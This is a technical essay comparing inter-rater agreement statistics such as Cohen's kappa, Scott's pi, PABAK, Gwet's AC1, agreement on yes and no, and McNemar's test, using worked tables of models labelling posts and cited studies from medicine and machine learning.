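In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two apparent paradoxes in kappa. *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* (Hertzberg, Xu and Haber, 2006) reprints Feinstein and Cicchetti's tables, each with 100 subjects.

| | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Yes-rates | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
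| **First paradox** | 40, 9, 6, 45 | 49%, 46% | 85% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | 80, 10, 5, 5 | 90%, 85% | 85% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| **Second paradox** | 45, 15, 25, 15 | 60%, 70% | 60% | 54% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| | 25, 35, 5, 35 | 60%, 30% | 60% | 46% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The first paradox is that kappa can be low when raw agreement is high. Tables A and C show the same thing, with a rare yes instead of a rare no. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a real case. Two examiners rated 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18. The article shows that kappa would be 0.77 if the same 53 matches were split into 27 shared yeses and 26 shared noes.

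In the second paradox, two pairs have the same raw agreement, but the pair whose yes-rates differ greatly gets twice the kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) calls this the opposite of what one would want.

Feinstein and Cicchetti's second example combines two effects. The average yes-rate is 65% for the first pair and 45% for the second, and being closer to one half raises kappa by itself. If the second pair kept its 25 shared yeses and 35 shared noes but its 40 disagreements were split evenly, 20 in each direction, both yes-rates would be 45% and kappa would be 0.19. About half of the rise from 0.13 to 0.26 thus comes from the average yes-rate, and the rest comes from the difference between the two labellers' yes-rates.

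In general, if *a* and *d* stay the same, kappa is lowest when the two labellers have equal yes-rates. Fixing *a* and *d* also fixes the sum of the yes-rates, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. Chance agreement is therefore highest when the yes-rates are equal, so the same raw agreement exceeds chance by less. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves this for any number of categories.

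The second paradox is consistent with the penalty for different yes-rates. The penalty makes kappa lower than phi for the same table, while the paradox is a difference in kappa between two tables. Table D has 150 disagreements, all in one direction, and a kappa of 0.35. With 75 in each direction, kappa would fall to 0.31. Phi would fall further, from 0.46 to 0.31, so the penalty reduces the paradox but does not remove it.

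### Should a measure of agreement depend on the yes-rate?

Kappa's defenders argue that it should depend on how common each label is, because high raw agreement is easier to reach when one label dominates. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that two labellers who each say yes 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of items, even if they try to disagree. Raw agreement of 80% would be respectable if each said yes half the time, but here it is the lowest possible, and kappa is −0.11.

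The examiners' ratings support this defence. Both examiners marked 52 eyes "breeding yes". At least one examiner marked each of the other eight "breeding no", but they agreed on only one of those eight. Anyone relying on these examiners to identify animals that should not breed has good reason to worry. In the rearranged table, which has a kappa of 0.77, the examiners agree on 26 "breeding no" eyes.

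*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, however, raises two objections to kappa. First, labellers may give most items the same label because they correctly recognise that most items belong in that category, and kappa does not reflect this expertise. Second, kappa's chance model is unrealistic because it assumes that labellers always guess.

The second objection is right if kappa is meant to correct for luck. Chance agreement is 94.2% in Table C, but it is implausible that the two labellers guessed on every post and matched by luck on 942 of them. Chance agreement can still serve as a baseline, because it is how often two labellers with these yes-rates would match if one set of labels carried no information about the other. This doesn't require anyone to guess.

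Kappa does increase somewhat when both models recognize the common label, so the first objection goes too far. Suppose that 910 of the 1,000 posts in Table C are obviously harmless and both models label them no. The other 90 posts are hard, and the models label these independently, each choosing yes a third of the time. On the hard posts, we expect both models to choose yes on 10, only the first model to choose yes on 20, only the second on 20, and neither on 40. Kappa for these counts is zero. Adding the 910 easy posts gives exactly Table C, where kappa is 0.31, all of it due to agreement about which posts are obviously harmless.

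As more obviously harmless posts are added to Table C, kappa approaches 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), which is one third, but never passes it. Adding such posts to Table A would raise its kappa from 0.92 towards 0.96. So making yes labels rarer doesn't lower kappa if the added posts are ones that both models correctly label no. Kappa is low in Table C because the models have 40 disagreements and only 10 shared yeses. A sample with few harmful posts often produces a table like this, because false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

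Hertzberg and colleagues offer a model in which kappa's behaviour makes sense. Some items are easy, and both labellers always agree on them. On the rest, the labellers answer independently, possibly with different yes-rates. The estimated share of easy items is 0.70 and 0.32 for the two tables in the first paradox, the same values as kappa. For the second paradox it is 0.13 and 0.33, a wider gap than kappa gives. Labellers who guess at different rates match by luck less often, so the same raw agreement implies more easy items.

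This explanation assumes that easy and hard items have the same underlying yes-rate. Under that assumption, the estimate for Table C is that only 31% of posts are easy and that the two models label the other 69% at random, with a yes-rate of 3%. In content moderation, it is more plausible that most harmless posts are easy and the hard posts are near the boundary. The 910 easy posts and 90 hard ones described above produce the same four counts, so we can't determine from the table alone which account is true.

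PABAK and Gwet's AC1 are the best-known attempts to replace kappa with a steadier statistic. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend Bangdiwala's *B*, which is (*a*² + *d*²) divided by [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) + (*c* + *d*)(*b* + *d*)]. They found it less sensitive to the yes-rates than kappa. But *B* is also high for unrelated labellers when yes is rare. If two labellers independently say yes to 3% of posts each, *B* is 0.94, so a high *B* doesn't show that the labellers responded to the same features of the posts.

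### A test on a million tables

In 2022 two researchers compared eleven coefficients, including kappa, phi and AC1, on all 1,028,789 possible two-by-two tables with 1 to 68 items. They concluded that kappa measures association and is a poor measure of agreement. Of the eleven, they considered only AC1 and a coefficient called *G* to be authentic measures of agreement.

They had used *G* (twice the raw agreement minus one, the same as PABAK) as the benchmark. They chose it partly because earlier theoretical work favoured it, and partly because its significance tests conflicted least with those of the other coefficients.

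Using *G* as the benchmark largely determines the result. *G* depends only on raw agreement, so a coefficient scores well by staying close to raw agreement. Kappa adjusts for the yes-rates, so it must differ from *G* whenever one label is common. If kappa had been the benchmark, phi would have scored very well and *G* badly.

The researchers also examined all 47,905 tables with 64 items and found that kappa's significance test disagreed with *G*'s in about 21% of them. They counted these disagreements as mistakes by kappa's test, but *G*'s test checks whether raw agreement differs from 50%, while kappa's checks whether the labels are related. Suppose two labellers each say yes to 16 of 64 items, with counts of 4, 12, 12 and 36. Kappa is zero, so its test finds no significant relationship. It would be odd to call this result a mistake, because these are exactly the counts expected from unrelated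 labellers. *G*'s test finds significant agreement because raw agreement is 62.5%.

Kappa measures both association and agreement, so the study is only partly right to call it a measure of association. Kappa is zero exactly when phi is zero, and equals phi when the yes-rates match. But kappa reaches 1 only when every label matches. In Table D, the labels are as strongly associated as the yes-rates allow, so *H*, which measures only association, is 1, while kappa is 0.35 because some labels differ.

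### Scott's pi

Scott's pi, which William Scott proposed in 1955, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. It replaces both labellers' yes-rates with their average, *p̄*, so chance agreement is *p̄*² + (1 − *p̄*)². According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, pi assumes that both labellers have the same probability of saying yes, while kappa allows their probabilities to differ.

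Pi's chance agreement is higher than kappa's by (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²/2, so pi is never above kappa. The two statistics are equal when the yes-rates are equal, as in Tables A, B and C, where pi is 0.92, 0.78 and 0.31. In Table D, where the yes-rates differ, phi is 0.46, kappa is 0.35 and pi is 0.31.

Pi depends only on raw agreement and the average yes-rate, so it is the same whichever labeller gives the extra yeses. For example, pi stays at 0.31 if we split Table D's disagreements evenly. This removes the part of the second paradox that comes from the two labellers having different yes-rates. Feinstein and Cicchetti's two tables still have different pi values, 0.12 and 0.19, but only because the average yes-rate differs between the tables.

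Pi can be negative for unrelated labellers if their yes-rates differ. It is −0.11 for Bland's Observers A and C, although C's labels carry no information about A's. Hertzberg and colleagues count this against pi, but whether it is a flaw depends on whether the score should treat a difference in yes-rates as disagreement.

In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues had language models mark answers to trivia questions "correct" or "incorrect" and compared the marks with human ones. They switched from kappa to Scott's pi, arguing that kappa's chance term adjusts for differences between labellers that researchers want to measure. Llama-3 8B agreed with the human marks well over 80% of the time, but its reported pi was only 0.59. However, the formula their appendix gives for pi is the one for Cohen's kappa, so it is unclear which statistic they calculated. Switching to pi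 would not remove the effect of a rare label anyway.

### More than two labellers

With three or more labellers, one two-by-two table no longer holds all the labels. Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, despite its name, by counting matching pairs of labels on each item. If *m* labellers label an item and *x* of them say yes, there are *x*(*m* − *x*) mismatched pairs out of *m*(*m* − 1)/2. Averaging the share of mismatched pairs over all items gives the observed disagreement, *D*, and

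Fleiss' kappa = 1 − *D* / (2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)),

where *p̄* is the average yes-rate of all the labellers.

Suppose three models label 1,000 posts. All three say yes to 10 posts, exactly two say yes to 15, only one says yes to 30, and none says yes to the other 945. They give 90 yeses in 3,000 labels, so *p̄* is 3%. On each of the 45 posts where they differ, two of the three pairs mismatch, which makes 90 mismatches in 3,000 pairs, or 3%. Unrelated labellers would mismatch on 5.82% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa is therefore 1 − 3/5.82, or 0.48, although 97% of pairs match. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* confirms that, with several labellers, kappa can still be low when agreement is high and still depends on the balance of categories.

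Another option is to average Cohen's kappa over every pair of labellers, which gives Light's kappa. *Inequalities between multi-rater kappas* (Warrens, 2010) compares this version with Fleiss' kappa and others. Light's kappa uses each labeller's own yes-rate, but it is undefined if any two labellers both answer no to every item. Gwet warns in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the variance formula researchers commonly use with Fleiss' kappa is not valid for confidence intervals.

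Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed with expected disagreement. It can handle any number of labellers, items that some labellers skipped, and graded scales as well as categories. For two labellers and complete yes/no data, alpha equals pi plus (1 − pi)/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of items and the second term corrects for small samples. With 1,000 posts, alpha and pi differ by less than 0.001 in all four tables, and alpha for Table C is 0.31.

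## Raw agreement, PABAK, AC1 and separate rates for yes and no

Most agreement coefficients start from the share of items on which two labellers disagree. They differ in what they divide it by. If δ is the observed share of disagreements, then

coefficient = 1 − δ / baseline disagreement.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, consider kappa easier to interpret in this form than as agreement above chance. Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 can all be written this way. Many researchers use PABAK or AC1 instead of kappa when one label is rare. In the table below, *p̄* is the average of the two labellers' yes-rates.

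| | Baseline disagreement | Table A | Table B | Table C | Table D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cohen's kappa** | *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁) | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| **Scott's pi** | 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| **PABAK** | 1/2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| **AC1** | 1 − 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

The labellers disagree on 4% of posts in each of Tables A, B and C. For Table C, kappa divides this 0.04 by 0.058, PABAK divides it by 0.5 and AC1 by 0.942. As yes becomes rarer from Table A to Table C, kappa falls, PABAK stays the same and AC1 rises.

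Raw agreement has the same form with a baseline of 1. Since AC1's baseline lies between one half and 1, AC1 is never below PABAK and never above raw agreement. When one label is very rare, AC1 and raw agreement are almost equal.

### Merits and limits of raw agreement

Raw agreement requires no theory of how labellers guess, and it shows directly how many mismatches someone would have to review.

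de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, defend such absolute measures with an analogy. Weighing scales with an error of half a kilogram are good enough for adults, whose weights differ by 50 kg or more, but not for newborn babies. The error is the same in both cases, but it is much larger compared with the differences among babies. In their view, raw agreement resembles the half kilogram, whereas kappa compares the error with the variation in the sample. A doctor who asks whether a colleague would reach the same diagnosis wants the absolute figure.

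Raw agreement is almost always high when one label is rare. Two labellers who each say yes to 2% of posts will agree on 96% of posts even if they never flag the same one, so they would pass a project's 90% agreement requirement.

### PABAK

PABAK's baseline of one half is the share of items on which two labellers would disagree if each tossed a fair coin for every item. PABAK then equals twice the raw agreement minus one.

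The name PABAK, short for prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, comes from a 1993 paper by Byrt, Bishop and Carlin, but the statistic is older. Xie's *Agree or Disagree?* traces it to a 1954 coefficient called *S* and lists several later reinventions, including Holley and Guilford's *G* of 1964.

Byrt and colleagues described a table's imbalance with two numbers. The prevalence index, PI, is (*a* − *d*)/*n*, and the bias index, BI, is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, which equals the difference between the yes-rates. They showed that

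kappa = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²).

If both indices are zero, kappa equals PABAK. Replacing *a* and *d* with their average, and *b* and *c* with theirs, makes both indices zero without changing raw agreement. In Table C, *a* and *d* are 10 and 950, so both become 480, while *b* and *c* remain 20. The result is Table A, and the same replacement also turns Table B into Table A. Table C's PABAK of 0.92 is therefore the kappa of Table A, in which the labellers agree on 480 harmful posts instead of 10.

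PABAK adds no information to raw agreement, since 96% agreement always gives a PABAK of 0.92. It can also mislead readers who take it for a corrected kappa, because the adjustment removes the yes-rates, which determine how often unrelated labellers would match. Xie also objects to the fixed baseline, but for the opposite reason, arguing that it makes the coefficient too low when one label dominates.

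### How AC1 estimates guessing

Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in the early 2000s. In AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet explains that labellers classify easy items from what they see and guess only on hard ones. An item can be easy for one labeller and hard for the other. A match counts as chance agreement if at least one of the two guessed. AC1 estimates how often the labellers would agree if we removed all the items on which they matched by chance.

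The calculation for Table C goes as follows:

1. If at least one labeller guesses by tossing a fair coin, the two agree half the time.
2. Gwet estimates the share of posts with a guess as 4*p̄*(1 − *p̄*). With a yes-rate of 3%, this is 11.6%.
3. Chance agreement is half of that, or 5.8%.
4. AC1 is (0.96 − 0.058)/(1 − 0.058), or 0.96.

The second step is the hardest to defend. Its formula gives 100% when half the labels are yes and zero when all the labels are the same. Gwet reasons that coin tosses would produce an even split, whereas raters who put every item in one category must not be guessing. But an even split doesn't show that anyone guessed, since half the posts may really be harmful. For Table A, the formula implies that at least one labeller guessed on every post. If so, the labellers would have agreed on about 50% of posts, but they agreed on 96%.

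Gwet's other assumptions provide a better estimate of the share of posts with a guess. In the model, two labellers never disagree on a post that both find easy, and they disagree on half of the rest. The share of posts with a guess is therefore twice the share of disagreements. Disagreements make up 4% of posts in each of Tables A, B and C, so the share with a guess is 8%. Chance agreement is then 4%, and the coefficient is (0.96 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04), or 0.96, for all three tables. Nothing in the model makes the score depend on the yes-rate, and AC1 rises from Table A to Table C only because of the approximation in the second step.

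A separate problem is Gwet's assumption that an unsure labeller is equally likely to guess yes or no. Other researchers have suggested that an unsure labeller guesses yes about as often as it says yes in general. Gwet rejects this, arguing that a rater who thinks one category is more likely should choose it, and that such a choice is not random. But two labellers who both answer no whenever they are unsure will agree on many posts without having recognised anything in them.

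### Two labellers who never read the posts

As an extreme case, suppose two labellers each mark 2% of 10,000 posts as harmful at random, independently and without reading them. Table E shows the expected counts.

| **Table E** | Second: yes | Second: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: yes** | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| **First: no** | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Compare it with Table C, whose labellers agree just as often:

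| | Table C | Table E |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw agreement** | 96% | 96% |
| **PABAK** | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| **AC1** | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| **Kappa and phi** | 0.31 | 0 |
| **Agreement on yes** | 33% | 2% |
| **Agreement on no** | 98% | 98% |

In Table C, but not in Table E, the second labeller is more likely to say yes when the first does. Raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 don't distinguish the two pairs of labellers. AC1 is even slightly higher for the pair who drew lots (Table E), at 0.959 against 0.958.

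Vach and Gerke explain why. AC1's chance term, 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*), is how often two unrelated labellers with the same yes-rate would *disagree*. One minus this term, the baseline in the first table above, is how often they would agree. Kappa divides the observed disagreement by the expected disagreement, while AC1 divides it by the expected agreement, a comparison Vach and Gerke call counterintuitive. The two coefficients therefore move in opposite directions as yes becomes rarer.

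For unrelated labellers with equal yes-rates, AC1 is zero at a yes-rate of 50%, 0.78 at 10% and 0.94 at 3%. The 0.96 for Table C is therefore barely above what its labellers would have scored by assigning their yeses at random. AC1 can be high even when labellers agree as little as their yes-rates allow. Two labellers who each say yes to 90% of items must agree on at least 80% of them, and at that minimum AC1 is still 0.76.

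Xie considers it an advantage that AC1 rises when one label dominates, because we would expect high reliability when two professionally qualified raters agree on nearly everything. Xie also finds a kappa of zero hard to accept when such raters agree on 90% of cases. This argument is reasonable if we already know that the raters are qualified, but it doesn't help when we are using the labels to find out whether a model or a persona can recognise harmful posts.

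Gwet also argued from simulations that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that the simulations took their "true" value from the same framework that produced AC1, so AC1 could be expected to come closer to it. They object to treating AC1 as a substitute for kappa, but they don't rule out a separate use for it.

### Agreement on yes and agreement on no

We can report two numbers instead of one. Agreement on yes is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), and agreement on no is 2*d*/(2*d* + *b* + *c*). The two labellers gave 2*a* + *b* + *c* yes labels in total, and for 2*a* of these the other labeller also said yes. Agreement on yes is therefore the chance that a yes label picked at random has a matching yes from the other labeller.

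| | Table A | Table B | Table C | Table D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement on yes** | 96% | 80% | 33% | 40% |
| **Agreement on no** | 96% | 98% | 98% | 91% |

Lee Dice described the measure in 1945. Cicchetti and Feinstein introduced it to the medical literature in 1990 to address kappa's paradoxes, and de Vet and colleagues recommend it to doctors as the most informative summary of a two-by-two table.

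De Vet and colleagues give an example in which two rheumatologists judge from 46 pairs of X-rays whether joint damage has progressed. They made up the counts to imitate the results of a real study.

| | Both say progression | Both say no progression | Disagreements | Kappa | Agreement on progression | Agreement on no progression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X-rays in time order** | 33 | 5 | 8 | 0.45 | 89% | 56% |
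| **X-rays in random order** | 13 | 25 | 8 | 0.63 | 76% | 86% |

Raw agreement is 83% in both rows, but kappa is higher for the random order. The separate rates show that, with the X-rays in time order, a colleague would probably confirm a finding of progression but would confirm a finding of no progression only slightly more than half the time. The two findings have different consequences for a patient, so a doctor needs both rates.

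Raw agreement is the average of the two rates, weighted by how common each label is. For Table C, this is 0.03 × 33% + 0.97 × 98%, or 96%. If agreement on yes fell to zero, raw agreement would drop by only one percentage point. *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* (2025) reports a similarly wide gap in practice, with an average agreement of 25% on the presence of findings and 97% on their absence.

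Machine-learning researchers call agreement on yes the F1 score. They treat one labeller's answers as correct and take the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the other labeller's yeses that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct yeses that the other labeller found). This equals 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*). Swapping the labellers exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 the same, so we can use it even when neither labeller is an authority.

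Some researchers prefer the Jaccard coefficient, *a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*), which is the share of posts that both labellers marked yes out of those that at least one marked yes. It is 20% for Table C. Vanbelle and colleagues show that each measure can be calculated from the other, so the two measures always rank pairs of labellers in the same order.

Agreement on yes can mislead when the two labellers' yes-rates differ. In Table D, the second labeller confirms every yes from the first, but the first confirms only a quarter of the second's yeses. Agreement on yes is 40%, which describes neither direction. If one model will screen posts for another, the two shares are more useful than the combined figure.

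Neither rate corrects for chance. If two unrelated labellers both have a yes-rate of *p*, their expected agreement on yes is also *p*. This is 2% in Table E, but it would be 90% for labellers who say yes to 90% of posts at random. De Vet and colleagues accept that the rates depend on how common each label is, and argue that this dependence has a direct clinical meaning.

The missing correction for chance matters little for a rare label but a lot for a common one. In Table C, the agreement on yes is 33%, against 3% for unrelated labellers. The agreement on no is 98%, but unrelated labellers would reach 97%, so this rate is almost worthless as evidence that the labellers recognise harmless posts. Correcting either rate for chance gives kappa, 0.31. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* repeats a criticism that kappa underestimates agreement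 on a rare category, but in Table C kappa is only two points below the agreement on yes.

Agreement on yes also has a practical advantage, because its formula omits *d*. Adding 10,000 posts that both models correctly label harmless would raise the raw agreement in Table C from 96% to 99.6% but leave the agreement on yes at 33%.

### Studies that recommend AC1

*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a much-cited psychiatric study, used interviews with 67 patients at a hospital in Chiang Mai, Thailand. Two raters interviewed each patient, four to six weeks apart, and decided which of twelve personality disorders the patient had. The researchers left out four of the eight pairs of raters because those pairs had seen too few patients. The other four pairs had seen 53 patients and gave 48 two-by-two tables.

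Raw agreement averaged 97%, AC1 0.95 and kappa 0.82. AC1 never fell below 0.75, while kappa was zero in four tables. Wongpakaran and colleagues, who included Gwet, concluded that AC1 is better and more stable than kappa.

The study shows that AC1 is steadier than kappa, but not that it is more accurate, because the study had no independent measure of the raters' reliability. AC1 always lies between PABAK and raw agreement, which are close together when raw agreement is high. Raw agreement averaged 97% here, so AC1 had to stay close to it. The comparison also rests on only 17 tables. In the other 31, the raters agreed on every patient and the study lists both kappa and AC1 as 1, although kappa is undefined in the 10 tables where neither rater diagnosed anyone.

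In each of the four tables with a kappa of zero, one rater diagnosed the disorder in a single patient and the other diagnosed it in nobody. AC1 for these tables was between 0.86 and 0.89. With only eight or ten patients per table and no agreed diagnoses, there is little evidence of how well the raters can recognise the disorder, and neither statistic shows this.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. One question was whether each trial had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. The evaluators answered "community" 4, 0 and 6 times. Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88, although the second evaluator never answered "community" and so disagreed with the others whenever they did. On another question, about the trials' design, kappa was 0.23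 and AC1 was 0.78. Zec and colleagues report that the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs, which is a reason to trust the low kappa more than the high AC1.

The choice of coefficient can also change how agreement is described. Many researchers describe kappa with a scale by Landis and Koch, on which values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (2026) compares raters on 1,170 decisions about whether a given reason for using a catheter applied to a patient. One rater agreed with the senior rater on 91.2% of decisions, which the scale would label "substantial" based on kappa (0.63) but "almost perfect" based on AC1 (0.89).

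The reported percentages imply that the senior rater said yes 133 times, and that the other rater said yes to 109 of those and to 79 others. Their agreement on yes was therefore 68%, which few people would call almost perfect. Vach and Gerke reject using Landis and Koch's scale for AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) also advises against it, on the grounds that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable.

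### An experiment with known answers

In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested the coefficients on a task where they knew every right answer. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers assembled 384 sessions of 100 pairs each from a pool of 9,950 pairs of judgements. The sessions differed in the number of possible answers (two to eight), in difficulty, and in how evenly the right answers were spread, from 50/50 to 99/1.

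The researchers then needed a true reliability to compare with the coefficients. They reasoned that people who can't see which of two bars is longer will pick each one equally often, so two people who are both guessing will both be right as often as they are both wrong. They therefore calculated chance agreement as twice the share of pairs in which both people were wrong, and subtracted it from raw agreement to get true reliability.

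| | Variation in true reliability explained, all sessions | Average error, all sessions | Average value, two possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True reliability** | | | 0.54 |
| **Raw agreement** | 84% | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| **AC1** | 72% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| ***S*** **(PABAK for two answers)** | 69% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 31% | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Zhao and colleagues found that raw agreement predicted true reliability best, AC1 came closest to the true reliability value, and kappa did badly at both. When the split of correct answers between yes and no went from 50/50 to 99/1, true reliability stayed at about 0.55, but kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04. They conclude that researchers should be more cautious about kappa and trust raw agreement and AC1 more.

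This is the strongest evidence against kappa, but it depends on what they mean by reliability. With two possible answers, the share of items both people get right minus the share both get wrong equals the sum of their accuracies minus one, so the benchmark measures accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that kappa is a poor guide to accuracy when nearly all the right answers are the same. In such sessions, a person's answers differ from one another mostly because of mistakes, so a kappa near zero correctly indicates that the answers hardly distinguish one item from another.

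The labellers in Table E would score high on the same benchmark. If 2% of the posts are harmful, each labeller is right about 96% of the time without reading the posts, and their true reliability by this definition is 0.92.

Counting wrong matches twice is correct only if people in doubt choose both answers equally often. That was plausible for the bars, because the participants could not know which answer was more common. Zhao and colleagues leave it to later studies to test raters who expect one answer to be more common. Content moderators usually do, because they know that most posts are harmless. A moderator who answers no in every doubtful case will be right most of the time.

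## Choosing the statistic that answers the question

The two models in Table C agree on 96% of posts, yet their kappa is 0.31. Someone who wants to replace one model with a cheaper one may care most about the 96%, but someone who needs both to find the same harmful posts should worry about the kappa. It is therefore best to decide how the statistic will be used before calculating it.

| Question | Suitable statistics | Statistics that can mislead |
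|---|---|---|
| Can one model replace another on this stream of items? | Raw agreement and both yes-rates | Kappa alone, or any figure from a balanced test set |
| Do they pick out the same rare items? | Agreement on yes, with kappa | Raw agreement, PABAK, AC1 |
| Do they apply one criterion with different strictness? | Yes-rates, McNemar's test and *H* | Kappa or phi alone |
| Do their underlying scores move together? | Correlation of the scores | Any statistic calculated from the labels |
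| Do they make the same mistakes? | Error consistency | Raw agreement, or kappa of the labels |

### Can one model replace another?

An operator who replaces a moderation model wants to know how many decisions will change, and in which direction. Raw agreement gives the number of changed decisions, and the yes-rates give the change in workload. If the first labeller is the current model and the second is its replacement, the switch in Table C changes 40 of every 1,000 decisions. Twenty posts lose their flag and 20 others gain one, so reviewers still have 30 flagged posts to check. In Table D, no post loses its flag but 150 gain one, so reviewers have 200 posts to check instead of 50.

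These three percentages also determine the rest of the table. The share of items that both labellers mark yes is

*a*/*n* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + raw agreement − 1)/2,

which is (0.03 + 0.03 + 0.96 − 1)/2, or 1%, for Table C. The other cells follow by subtraction, so a reader who has the three percentages can work out kappa, AC1 or any other statistic of the table.

Raw agreement alone is not enough. In Table C, a replacement for the second labeller that never flagged anything would agree with the first labeller on 97% of posts, more than the second labeller does. Its yes-rate of zero would reveal the problem.

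Kappa is less useful here because it compares the replacement with an unrelated labeller, which nobody is proposing to use. But the low kappa in Table C is still a warning, since 20 of the 30 flagged posts would be different. If losing a flag is worse than gaining one, the operator should look at *b* and *c* separately instead of adding them.

The items must come from the stream the replacement will work on, because a balanced test set gives too little weight to false alarms.

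### Do they pick out the same rare items?

If a yes leads to action, such as removing a post or reading an article in full, agreement on yes is the natural statistic to start with. Adding kappa accounts for the agreement expected by chance, which matters most when yes is common.

Sometimes one direction of disagreement matters much more than the other. In a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, researchers first screen titles and abstracts for relevance. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 to measure agreement, on the grounds that kappa is unsuited to imbalanced data. It also counts "lost evidence", the relevant studies that a model wrongly excludes. Reviewers usually catch wrongly included studies when they read the full text, but they don't look at the excluded ones again.

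An invented example shows why the separate count matters. Two models screen 1,000 articles, of which 50 are relevant according to the reference labels.

| | Relevant, included | Relevant, lost | Irrelevant, included | Raw agreement with reference | AC1 | Kappa | Agreement on yes (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model X** | 30 | 20 | 0 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.74 | 75% |
| **Model Y** | 45 | 5 | 25 | 97% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 75% |

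Model X loses four times as many relevant articles as Model Y, but no summary statistic in the table is better for Model Y. AC1, kappa and raw agreement are slightly higher for Model X. Anyone choosing a model for this job should first compare how many relevant articles each one loses.

### Do they apply one criterion with different strictness?

Two labellers may have the same idea of what is harmful but differ in how much harm they tolerate. One will then say yes less often than the other, and mostly to items the other also labels yes.

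A difference in yes-rates could also be luck. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks this from the disagreements alone. If both labellers have the same underlying yes-rate, each disagreement is equally likely to fall in *b* or in *c*, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*),

and it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time when the underlying yes-rates are equal. For Table D it is 150²/150, or 150, which rules out luck.

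When there are few disagreements, calculating the coin-toss probability directly is better. Of the 94 schoolchildren in Bland's data, 2 admitted to smoking only on the questionnaire and 6 only in the interview. Eight coin tosses give a split at least this uneven 29% of the time, so the difference between the yes-rates of 67% and 71% may well be due to luck.

McNemar's test does not measure whether the labels match. The statistic is zero for Table E, where both labellers chose their yeses at random, because each of the two disagreement cells holds 196 posts. In a large sample, even a trivial difference in yes-rates can be statistically significant. If two models label 100,000 posts and their disagreements split 60 to 100, the statistic is 10, but the yes-rates differ by only 0.04 percentage points. A report should give the size of the difference along with the test result.

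If the yes-rates differ, *H* measures how far the stricter labeller's yeses fall within the other's. Both pairs below have yes-rates of 5% and 20%.

| | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | McNemar's statistic | Kappa | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Table D** | 50, 0, 150, 800 | 150 | 0.35 | 1 |
| **Another pair** | 20, 30, 180, 770 | 107 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

In the second pair, the stricter labeller flags 30 posts that the more lenient one accepts. Different cutoffs on the same scale can't produce these disagreements, so the labellers must also differ in what they flag, or be inconsistent.

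An *H* of 1 is consistent with two models applying the same criterion, but doesn't prove that they do. A model that flagged every harmful post and also every post with a swear word would have an *H* of 1 with a model that flagged only the harmful ones. If the model that flags more posts produces scores, a better check is to raise its cutoff until both models flag the same number, then see whether they flag the same posts.

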